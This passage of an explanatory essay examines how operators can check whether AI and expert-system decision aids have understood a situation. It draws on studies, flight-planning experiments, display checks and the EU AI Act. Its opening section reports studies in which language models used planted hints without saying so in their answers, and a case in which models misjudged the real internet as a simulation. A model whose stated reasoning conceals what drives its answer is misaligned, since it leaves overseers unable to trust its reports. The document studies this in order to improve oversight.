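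These figures depend heavily on the method. An earlier study from 2025 found 39% for DeepSeek-R1, while Young found 74.8%, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. A second method of classifying the same responses raised his overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. The rate also varied with the type of hint. When the hint was a supposed earlier answer, models acknowledged it only 35.5% of the time, which is worrying for an aid that keeps a record of its own past advice.

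Using a rough keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A product that shows only the answer would therefore hide most of the evidence that an operator could have used.

A planted hint resembles a mistaken note from the previous shift, which in a real control room can end up in the material a language model reads. An operator would want to be told that the advice is based on the note.

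### Does faithfulness improve with better models?

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained an answer by describing a change to the input that would produce a different one. Researchers could test these explanations by making the change. Larger models were much better at naming changes that did alter their answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success.

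Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and whether it acknowledges a hint. The two results are compatible, because predicting what would change an answer is a different skill from disclosing what did change it. The predictions may be more useful to an operator. An engineer can test in advance a claim such as "I would leave the inlet open if the level were below 90%", but the claim is about the rule and doesn't help the operator determine the present level.

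*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal features that are active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons in writing. Across five models and four datasets, the two sets mostly matched. Switching off the shared features showed which ones the answer depended on, and some of these did not appear in the written reasoning. So even when a model's written reasoning roughly matches how it reasons internally, the text can leave out something the answer depends on.

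### A mistaken premise

The AI company Anthropic describes a case of false situation awareness in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In its reasoning, one model treated 72% of the outputs it received as part of the simulation and clearly identified only 1% as real. Separate copies of the same model, shown those outputs one at a time, judged 79% of them to be real. Anthropic had first reported that the models believed they were in a simulation, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from their stated reasoning alone. When researchers made the evidence look more real, the model wrote more often that its surroundings might be real, but its actions changed significantly only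 when it was given an unambiguous statement.

### A lookout for remote ship operators

Written reports can still help an operator who can check them. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built Semantic Lookout, an aid for people who supervise autonomous vessels from shore. It covers the time between an alarm and the operator taking control, when the vessel may face something that ordinary collision avoidance can't interpret, such as a diver's flag.

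The aid receives one picture from the forward camera. A separate program identifies the water in the picture and draws up to 15 short, numbered paths that stay clear of everything else. A model that handles both images and text then returns three remarks of at most 15 words each, on the scene, its implications and the action to take. It also picks a path, or holds the vessel in position, and gives a confidence level. The operator can override it with a joystick at any time.

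The numbered paths are a real intermediate output, because the vessel can follow only those paths. If the program misclassifies a wet dock as water, the operator may see a path drawn across the dock. The operator can also easily check the model's description of the scene against the camera, but the model still has the whole picture available when it chooses a path, so its choice need not follow from that description.

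Christensen and colleagues tested the aid on 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire or a warning sign. They used an image generator to add the fires and signs to real photographs. Another language model scored the aid's remarks from 0 to 1 by comparing them with descriptions written by people. A version of GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.87, but took about 30 seconds. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds.

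Choosing a path was harder. The best model picked one that human raters found acceptable in 68% of scenes, compared with 45% for always holding position and 50% for always steering to starboard. With only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap.

In the worst quarter of responses, the models scored 0.16 for recognizing the hazard but 0.33 for the action they proposed. Some missed the flag that signaled divers and still advised slowing down or keeping clear, which is sensible near almost anything. An operator who read only the advice would have no reason to suspect that the model had missed the flag, but its description of the scene would reveal the mistake.

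*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that nine models acting as controllers often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions. Giving the models a sample transcript made the wording of eight of them more like a human controller's, but did not improve their scores from an automated judge.

Christensen and colleagues also ran the aid on a real vessel in five sessions with a diver's flag, triggering the alarm by hand. In one session, the model correctly reported a blue and white flag on a buoy to starboard and warned of divers. The reply took about 30 seconds, so the operator was reading a description of an outdated image. Operators asked for short text, for the hazard to be marked in the camera view, and for the time the system had last detected it. Five sessions are too few to show whether the reports improved operators' decisions.

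In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), people guided by a language model in a simulated rescue saved more victims per step, but no more in total. Eye tracking suggested that experts kept checking the scene while using the guidance, whereas novices relied on it more heavily.

### A manual search for air force analysts

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (September 2026) describe an aid for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance images by comparing them with a technical manual. Because the material is secret, the system runs without an internet connection.

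An analyst types a question and can attach an image. For a text question, the software finds the 20 most similar passages in its manuals, ranks them again with a slower and more precise method, and passes at most five to a language model, which writes an answer that cites its sources. Before indexing the manuals, the software also uses another model to convert their diagrams into written descriptions, so a passage may be based on one of these descriptions.

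The system has a few readable rules, because when an analyst rejects an answer and leaves a comment, the software adds the comment to later prompts as an instruction. After one reviewer asked for numbered lists in target descriptions, the model began to use them.

In the evaluation, four analysts took a ten-question test on electromagnetic waves and antennas with the manual open. Three scored 10 and one scored 8, and they took 26.5 minutes on average. The system scored 8 in 7.1 minutes. This matched only the lowest of the four analysts' scores, although Dantas and colleagues write that the system matched the human score.

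The 7.1 minutes also came from a mode in which the model gave only the letter of its answer. When it had to justify each answer, which the researchers consider essential for auditing, it took 20.3 minutes and still scored 8. A smaller model did worse with justifications, scoring 5 instead of 7. The researchers suggest that an early mistake in the written justification led the model to a wrong answer. But the two modes also used different randomness settings, and a gap of two questions could easily be chance.

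No analyst has yet used the system in a test. The four also wrote a target report by hand and rated the mental demand of writing it at 6 out of 7, which gives a baseline for a later comparison.

The citations are the modern counterpart of a rule trace. An analyst can open the manual at the cited page and check that a certain type of radar has a certain type of reflector. The analyst can't use the manual to check whether the object in the photograph has that reflector, because that is a fact about the situation. The test covered only the general knowledge in the manual, so it provides no evidence about how well the system interprets photographs.

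### A language model above a fault classifier

Plants already have specialized programs that diagnose faults from sensor data, and a language model could combine their output with alarms, maintenance records and technicians' notes. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether adding a language model improves the diagnosis. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each diagnosed 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant with six possible conditions. They first used only a summary of the plant data, then the same summary with a conventional classifier's diagnosis added.

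| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the classifier's verdict | 77.4% |
| Classifier alone | 83.3% |
| Whichever of the two separate diagnoses was right | 92.8% |

The classifier helped the language models, but an operator would have done better to read the classifier directly. The last row shows what a perfect choice between the two could have achieved. The language models more often failed to adopt the classifier's correct answers than switched to its wrong ones. They stayed wrong in 140 of the 295 cases where the classifier could have corrected them, and switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one in only 15 of 99 cases.

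Kim asked each model the same question twice before adding the verdict, to measure how often answers changed on their own. The medical removal tests would have benefited from this control. He chose a classifier that made enough mistakes for the comparison to be informative, so the gap in a real plant could be larger or smaller. The prompt told the models that the verdict was not physical evidence, which may have encouraged them to discount it, but the deficit persisted when he varied the instructions.

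A fluent summary on the operator's screen could therefore hide a better diagnosis made by the classifier. Displaying the classifier's diagnosis separately would at least let the operator see when the two disagree.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for recovering from plant faults that relies less on what the model writes. The language model only proposes actions, and a separate validator checks each one against explicit rules or a simulation before it is carried out. This brings back a readable *g*, and it works even if the model's stated reasons are unfaithful, because the validator doesn't use them. The validator still needs a starting state. If it takes the tank's level from sensor A, it will simulate closing the inlet on a tank that is 95% full, find nothing wrong and approve the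 action.

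## What an operator needs to judge whether the system has understood

When a system and its safeguards are wrong about the situation in the same way, only the operator is left to catch the error. Designers accept that a system will sometimes face a case they did not plan for, and they have often relied on the operator to notice. This is hard to do if the screen shows little evidence that something is wrong.

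### The user as data gatherer and filter

*Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) describes how a typical expert system of the time divided work between machine and user. The machine chooses which facts it needs, the user fetches them, the machine produces a solution, and the user accepts or rejects it. The user therefore gathers data and filters out bad solutions, but designers mostly built features for gathering data and for helping the user accept the result. Woods noted that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions, or how much expertise they need to do it.

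He also described a bind in which the user is responsible for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine, but can in practice only accept or reject its advice. If a mistaken override would have very serious consequences, some users will never override. Others will find grounds for calling the machine unreliable and always reject its advice, so neither group judges the case at hand.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians using an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The system chose the tests and the technicians carried them out. The work seldom went as smoothly as this arrangement requires, because instructions left out details, people made slips they had to undo, and some situations were beyond what the system could handle. Technicians who took an active part in the diagnosis could recover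 from these problems, but those who only supplied answers tended to follow the system when its diagnosis went wrong.

An incomplete instruction can cause errors. If the system asks for the voltage at a terminal without specifying whether the motor should be running, a technician who guesses wrong will enter an accurate reading taken under the wrong condition. To catch the mistake, the technician has to know which fault the system is investigating and what reading it expects.

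### Thirty pilots and a storm over Texas

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots a program for changing an aircraft's route in flight. It displayed the weather and the possible routes on a map, with fuel, arrival time and turbulence on a second screen. All the pilots had access to the same data. The program came in three versions, with ten pilots using each:

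- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes from one navigation point to the next, and the program calculated the fuel and times.
- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, they had both of these tools, and the program also proposed a route as soon as the case opened.

Each pilot worked through four cases. For the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers picked weather that would make the program give bad advice. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, and some were far too tall to fly over. A route to the west was the better choice, but the program treated the weather forecast as certain. When told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it sent the aircraft east, between two severe storms that could have grown together and very close to the forecast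 position of another intense one.

One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three with the on-request version and four with the automatic version. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the experiment, describes this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. On a standard exact test, a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if the versions made no difference.

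The first case gives firmer evidence that the program's proposals changed how pilots thought. The program suggested a reasonable route, and nine of the ten pilots in each of the two groups with computer-generated routes chose it. Only two of the sketching pilots chose that route, and six stayed further from the storm.

Layton and colleagues could explain the difference because the pilots had thought aloud. At one navigation point, the sketching pilots had to pick the next leg, so they zoomed in and saw that one option passed close to the forecast storm. This made them consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the program, 18 looked at it on the national map and decided it seemed fine.

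### Why "overreliance" explains so little

The pilots in the automatic group did not trust the program blindly. In the Texas case, nine of the ten worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of the on-request pilots.

Several of the pilots found the western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. They then chose the program's eastern route instead, without giving much thought to the storms beside it. One of these pilots said afterwards that he preferred the western route. He had considered an alternative, as a careful user should, but had not questioned the forecast that the program's proposal depended on.

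Removing the proposals would have caused other problems. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm and into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the sketching pilots had never looked at the winds. In the Texas case, one sketching pilot flew all the way around the storms to the east and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. The sketching pilot who chose the program's bad route had never seen the program suggest it.

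Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, consider the results from both groups together and conclude that a recommendation shown early in a person's own evaluation can influence how they assess the situation, as well as which solution they choose. The effect on assessment is more worrying, because the designers were relying on the operator's own assessment to catch the machine's mistakes.

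Hayes, Larson and Ravinder report in *Weasel* that research from 1997 found that bad suggestions appeared to do less harm when people explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's solution.

### Seven things to check

A pilot who sees only "fly east" can compare it with other routes, but can't tell what the program has misunderstood. These experiments and the earlier accidents suggest seven things an operator should be able to check. The last column of the table gives an invented example for a patient who has just come off a ventilator.

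| What to check | The operator's question | A possible answer on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Object and phase | Which patient is this about, and what stage of treatment has the system recorded? | Bed 4. On the T-piece since 18:10 (inferred). |
| Source and age | Where did this value come from, and when did it last change? | Carbon dioxide 45, airway sensor, changed 20 seconds ago. |
| Assumptions | What has the system taken for granted? | Staff have disconnected the ventilator. |
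| Blind spots | What could matter here that the system cannot sense or represent? | Cannot detect suctioning or whether the patient is awake. |
| Unexplained findings | Which readings does its account leave over? | Heart rate up by 20 in ten minutes: no cause found. |
| Expectation | If the system is right, what should happen next, and by when? | Carbon dioxide to stay between 40 and 48 until 18:30. |
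| Correction | How can I correct it, and what will change? | Press "Still on ventilator". Upper limit returns to 42. |

It must be very easy to see whether the map on the screen shows current or forecast weather. In the Texas case, some pilots planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map instead of the current one, apparently without realizing which they were viewing. One pilot, sketching a route, turned east to avoid storms near Pueblo that existed only in the forecast, and never considered the western route again. Layton and colleagues recommend making the state of the display highly salient, because showing it somewhere on the screen is not enough.

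Source and age matter for predictions as well as for sensor readings. A radar image shows where a storm is, while a forecast is someone's estimate of where it will be. If a program draws both in the same colours, the pilot has to remember which is which.

In the Texas case, the program could have displayed its crucial assumption in one line: "Assumes storms follow the forecast." Displaying this line might have raised the same doubt that the sketching pilots reached by zooming in, but nobody tested this.

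A designer can let users see and change a system's assumptions, as Hayes and colleagues did with Weasel, a program that helps military analysts work out how an enemy might arrange its forces. Weasel lists its assumptions about enemy behaviour as checkboxes, such as "Cover all avenues of approach". An analyst who doubts that the enemy will do this can untick the box, and Weasel no longer applies the rule.

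A blind spot is harder to display because the system has no record of it, but designers can at least list the ones they know about. For example, Weasel generates the enemy plans that best fit the current intelligence and does not look for ones that are unlikely but very dangerous. A commander would need to be told this, or they might assume its list covers every possible plan.

Many systems lack a causal model like ABEL's that can reveal findings they cannot explain. They could still list the readings that did not contribute to a conclusion, which is cruder but would give the operator specific readings to check.

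To correct a system, an operator needs a control for the thing it got wrong. The pilots with the on-request and automatic versions could relax the limits on turbulence and rain, and the program would then propose the western route. But those controls changed only what the pilot was willing to fly through. A pilot who doubted the forecast had no way to enter that the storm might drift 30 miles.

Seven lines are too many for an operator with a minute to act. A sensible compromise is to keep the phase, the age of the data and the expectation permanently on the screen, and to put the rest one button press away. This fits the advice in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025), which recommends permanent displays for complex, uncertain work and describes displays that pop up under set conditions as better suited to simple, predictable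 work. No experiment has tested the seven checks together, so it is unclear how many of them operators would use.

### Evidence from outside the system

An operator can read all seven answers and still be misled if every instrument in the room depends on the same sensor. Suppose a system misreads 20 cases out of 100, ten because of faulty sensors and ten because it misinterprets good readings. If all the operator's information comes from those sensors, the operator has no independent reading to check against when a sensor is faulty. Unless a faulty sensor behaves oddly, the operator can catch at most the ten misinterpretations, however good the display is.

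Woods compares a user's check on the machine to a backup for equipment. An engineer can back up a part with a second copy (a redundant design) or with a different kind of part that does the same job (a diverse one). Two identical parts may fail from the same cause. In Woods's terms, a user who works out a separate solution and compares it with the machine's is a redundant check. Woods leaves open which arrangement makes the whole system more reliable, but if a shared sensor is the problem, only a diverse check will help.

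Independent evidence can come from direct observation or prior knowledge as well as from another sensor. A nurse can look at the ventilator, and a ship's officer can look out of the window. The pilots knew that summer storms in Texas can grow quickly and unpredictably, while the program had no comparable information.

They did not always use that knowledge, though, so the timing of the system's estimate matters. If an operator reads "on the T-piece" before looking at the patient, the words may influence what he or she sees, so it would be better to look first. A display could prompt the nurse to enter the stage of treatment at the start of a shift, before showing its own estimate, and then highlight any disagreement. That would take a few seconds, which is acceptable at a handover but not for a missile crew with a minute left.

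Operators also need time to build an independent picture. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observes that they carry in their heads the results of predictions and decisions that will be useful later, rather than raw data about the process. Operators of manually controlled plants used to come in a quarter of an hour or more before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator just called to the screen by an alarm has had no such preparation and will probably start from whatever the system displays.

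Woods doubts that people can keep the skill needed to recognize a bad solution if they no longer practice producing solutions themselves. He describes an alternative in which the person proposes a plan and the machine criticizes it, for example by warning of a side effect. This requires the operator to assess the situation before the machine comments.

### When a failed prediction is the first sign

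Sometimes an operator can detect a broken sensor without a second instrument. In the tank example, sensor A is stuck at 95%, the inlet is closed and the pump draws 1% of the tank's capacity every minute. A working sensor that started at 95% would read 94% after one minute and 92% after three, but sensor A still reads 95%. If normal readings vary by one percentage point either way, the mismatch is clear by the third minute.

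The estimate *ŝ* implies a later reading *ô*, which the operator compares with the actual reading *o*. If the two differ by more than the usual noise, something is wrong with the estimate, the assumptions about how the process behaves, or the sensor.

A failed prediction is the earliest sign of an error when the correct and mistaken accounts of the situation agree on everything the operator can see now and differ only about what happens next. At Amsterdam, that sign was the thrust staying at idle once the aircraft had slowed to the selected speed, 24 seconds before the stall warning. In the tank example, a working sensor B would immediately give a different reading from sensor A, so the operator would not have to wait for a prediction to fail.

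A system's model of the situation can be wrong without ever producing a failed prediction. If water flows in through the inlet exactly as fast as the pump removes it, the level should stay constant, and the reading from a stuck sensor will match that forecast. The operator then needs to look into the tank, or change the flow briefly and watch whether the reading responds.

The system also has to keep its old predictions. Suppose the display recalculates its forecast every minute from the latest reading. Each time, the reading is 95% and the forecast for a minute later is 94%. The error is always one point, which is within the noise, so the operator could watch the display for an hour and see nothing unusual. If the first forecast had been drawn as a line and left in place, it would be 60 points below the reading by then.

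In their guideline on putting data in context, Jalaeian and colleagues similarly recommend showing current values beside past values and future expectations, partly so that people can see how well earlier projections matched reality. They also suggest highlighting how the predictions have changed. For example, a flight-planning program could overlay the forecast from an hour ago on the current radar image. A pilot who saw that the storms were 20 miles from their forecast positions would have good reason to avoid a narrow gap between two of them.

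An operator cannot tell from a mismatch alone what caused it. If the tank's reading stays at 95%, the sensor may be stuck, the pump may have stopped, or the expectation may have been wrong for this case. Jalaeian and colleagues mention marathon runners, whose resting heart rates can be low enough to set off hospital alarms repeatedly, even though the heart and the sensor are both fine, because the alarm limit is too high for them.

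### Measuring whether a display helps

A fair test of a display has to count both how often operators reject the system's reading of the situation when it is wrong and how often they accept it when it is right. An operator who rejects everything will catch every misreading but also reject every correct reading. Woods suggests modelling these judgments with signal detection theory, which separates how well people distinguish between correct and incorrect readings (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before rejecting one (the response criterion).

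In an invented example, operators judge 100 cases, 20 of which the system has misread. One group uses display A and another uses display B.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Misreadings caught, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Misreadings missed | 4 | 10 |
| Correct readings wrongly rejected, out of 80 | 8 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 1.64 |

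The hit rate is the share of misreadings that operators catch, so for display A it is 16/20. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct readings that they wrongly reject, 8/80. Sensitivity combines the two:

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For display A, *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. For display B, *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is 1.64. A d′ of zero would mean operators reject correct readings as often as wrong ones.

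Most of this would not show in the percentage of correct judgements alone. Operators are right in 88 cases with display A and 86 with display B, and someone who accepted everything without looking would be right in 80.

### Letting costs decide

With Display A, operators miss fewer misreadings but make more false rejections. Which display is better, as operators currently use them, depends on how much harm each error does. Let *M* be the harm from missing a misreading and *F* the harm from a false rejection.

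- Display A costs 4*M* + 8*F*.
- Display B costs 10*M* + 4*F*.

Display A leads to less harm than display B whenever 6*M* is greater than 4*F*, that is, when a miss is more than two-thirds as harmful as a false rejection. On a ventilator, a miss might mean an hour of too little air, and a false rejection might mean that a nurse makes an unnecessary check. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false rejection, the total harm is 48 units with display A and 104 with display B.

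However, false rejections can be the more serious error. At Three Mile Island, the operators cut back pumps that had correctly started on their own. If a false rejection is weighted three times as heavily as a miss, the weighted error total is 28 for display A and 22 for display B.

Even then, installing display B may be the wrong response. Display A has the higher sensitivity, so its operators could be trained to demand more evidence before rejecting a reading. Under the theory's usual assumptions, if they wrongly rejected only 5% of correct readings, as operators with display B do, they would still catch about 68% of the misreadings, or nearly 14 out of 20, compared with 10 for display B. Training can change the criterion, but operators who can't tell correct readings from misreadings need better information.

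The result also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it misreads only 2% of cases and the operators' miss and false-rejection rates stay the same. Over 1,000 cases, display A produces 4 misses and 98 false rejections, and display B produces 10 misses and 49 false rejections. Display A now prevents six misses but adds 49 false rejections, so it is better only if a miss does more than about eight times as much harm as a false rejection. A display can therefore come out ahead in a test with many planted errors but annoy people in daily use. Such a test may also overstate how well operators perform, because they are likely to be more watchful when errors are common.

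With only 20 misreadings for each display, a difference as large as 16 to 10 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so a real trial needs more cases. The researchers also have to score each judgement against the true state of the patient or plant, because scoring by outcome would count a misreading as harmless whenever the advice happened to be right.

The test of overlays in partly automated cars could not support this calculation, because it gave no false-alarm rate for any overlay.

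### What the AI Act requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act address some of the same issues for high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and many medical devices.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also requires the instructions to cover, among other things, the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

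Articles 13 and 14 cover two of the seven checks fairly well. Known blind spots belong in the Article 13 instructions, and Article 14 provides for correction, at least in the sense of overriding or stopping the system. Because the instructions are written in advance, however, an operator can learn from them that a sensor sometimes sticks, but not whether it is stuck now.

Neither article specifically requires the screen to show the age of a reading, the phase the system has recorded, a finding it can't explain or what it predicts will happen next. One supplier could argue that Article 14 requires this information indirectly, because operators cannot detect anomalies without it. Another could provide a confidence score and a stop button and argue that this is enough.

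Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The flight-planning results suggest that awareness alone will not achieve much. The pilots who accepted the bad route had often checked an alternative, which is what they would have been told to do in a warning about automation bias.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, both articles would start to apply on 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and on 2 August 2027 to AI built into products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Legislators took up that proposal in 2026, so the current consolidated text is a more reliable source for deadlines than the 2024 version.

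The two articles do not apply directly to aircraft or marine equipment, which have their own EU safety laws, and the Act excludes military systems. The Act would therefore not have covered the autothrottle or the Patriot battery in the cases where automation misread the situation.

### Aviation and nuclear rules

Aviation rules are more specific about phase. US certification rules for large aircraft require the automatic flight guidance system to indicate its current mode, including any armed modes and any changes between modes. A separate rule requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to allow the crew to intervene. A label such as RETARD indicates a mode, but the mode rule does not require the system to show the reading that triggered it.

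The nuclear industry has the most direct requirement for evidence about the true state. After Three Mile Island, US regulators required control rooms to have a direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed. A light that shows only that a valve was commanded to close would not satisfy this. The regulators also required an unambiguous indication that the core is not getting enough cooling. For some reactors, the rule itself gives an example that uses independent evidence, a combination of coolant level and temperature measurements.

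These nuclear rules are very clear because they name a particular valve and a particular danger, but they are based on the last accident. A general law like the AI Act can cover a fault that has not happened yet, but it leaves the designer to work out what the operator needs to see.

### Design heuristics and a taxonomy of requirements

Recent design guidance covers more of the seven checks than the law does. Jalaeian and colleagues drew on 120 articles to produce 14 heuristics, grouped under five activities that a human-machine team must carry out: detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting perspective and coordinating. Their guideline on context covers expectations, and another is to arrange data so that an unexpected event looks different from an expected one, even if the user can't yet tell what the event is. That could reveal an unexplained finding without the software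 having to identify it.

Most evidence for the heuristics concerns whether designers can use them. Eight practitioners tried an early set on five designs, and another 13 each used a revised set to evaluate two technologies, and their comments led to clearer guidelines. The trials did not measure whether operators catch more misreadings when displays follow the heuristics.

In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 engineering requirements from 14 sources, including NASA, the FAA and the standards body ISO, and sorted them into six categories and 21 subcategories. They then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 sources and could classify 412 of them (92%).

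The categories separate providing data from supporting a decision. Under "information sharing and awareness", a robot might report its telemetry and the status of its automation. Under "communication and decision support", it might suggest an action, explain its reasoning and notify the person when it has too little data to make a recommendation. That notification is one of the few requirements here that address gaps in what the system knows about the current case, and it works only for gaps the system can detect.

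None of the six main categories is specifically about comparing the robot's picture of the world with the world itself. An engineer could check a specification against every category and still leave the operator with no independent evidence that the picture is accurate. The taxonomy organizes requirements that people have already written, so this is not really a fault in it.

A requirement could also specify a result and leave the display to the designer. For the tank, it might state that trained operators must catch at least 16 of 20 planted misreadings while wrongly rejecting no more than 8 of 80 correct readings. Some of the misreadings would come from a sensor that sticks without triggering an alarm. A supplier could not meet this requirement with a longer manual or a more persuasive explanation, and a regulator could check it in a simulator before the system was installed in a plant.
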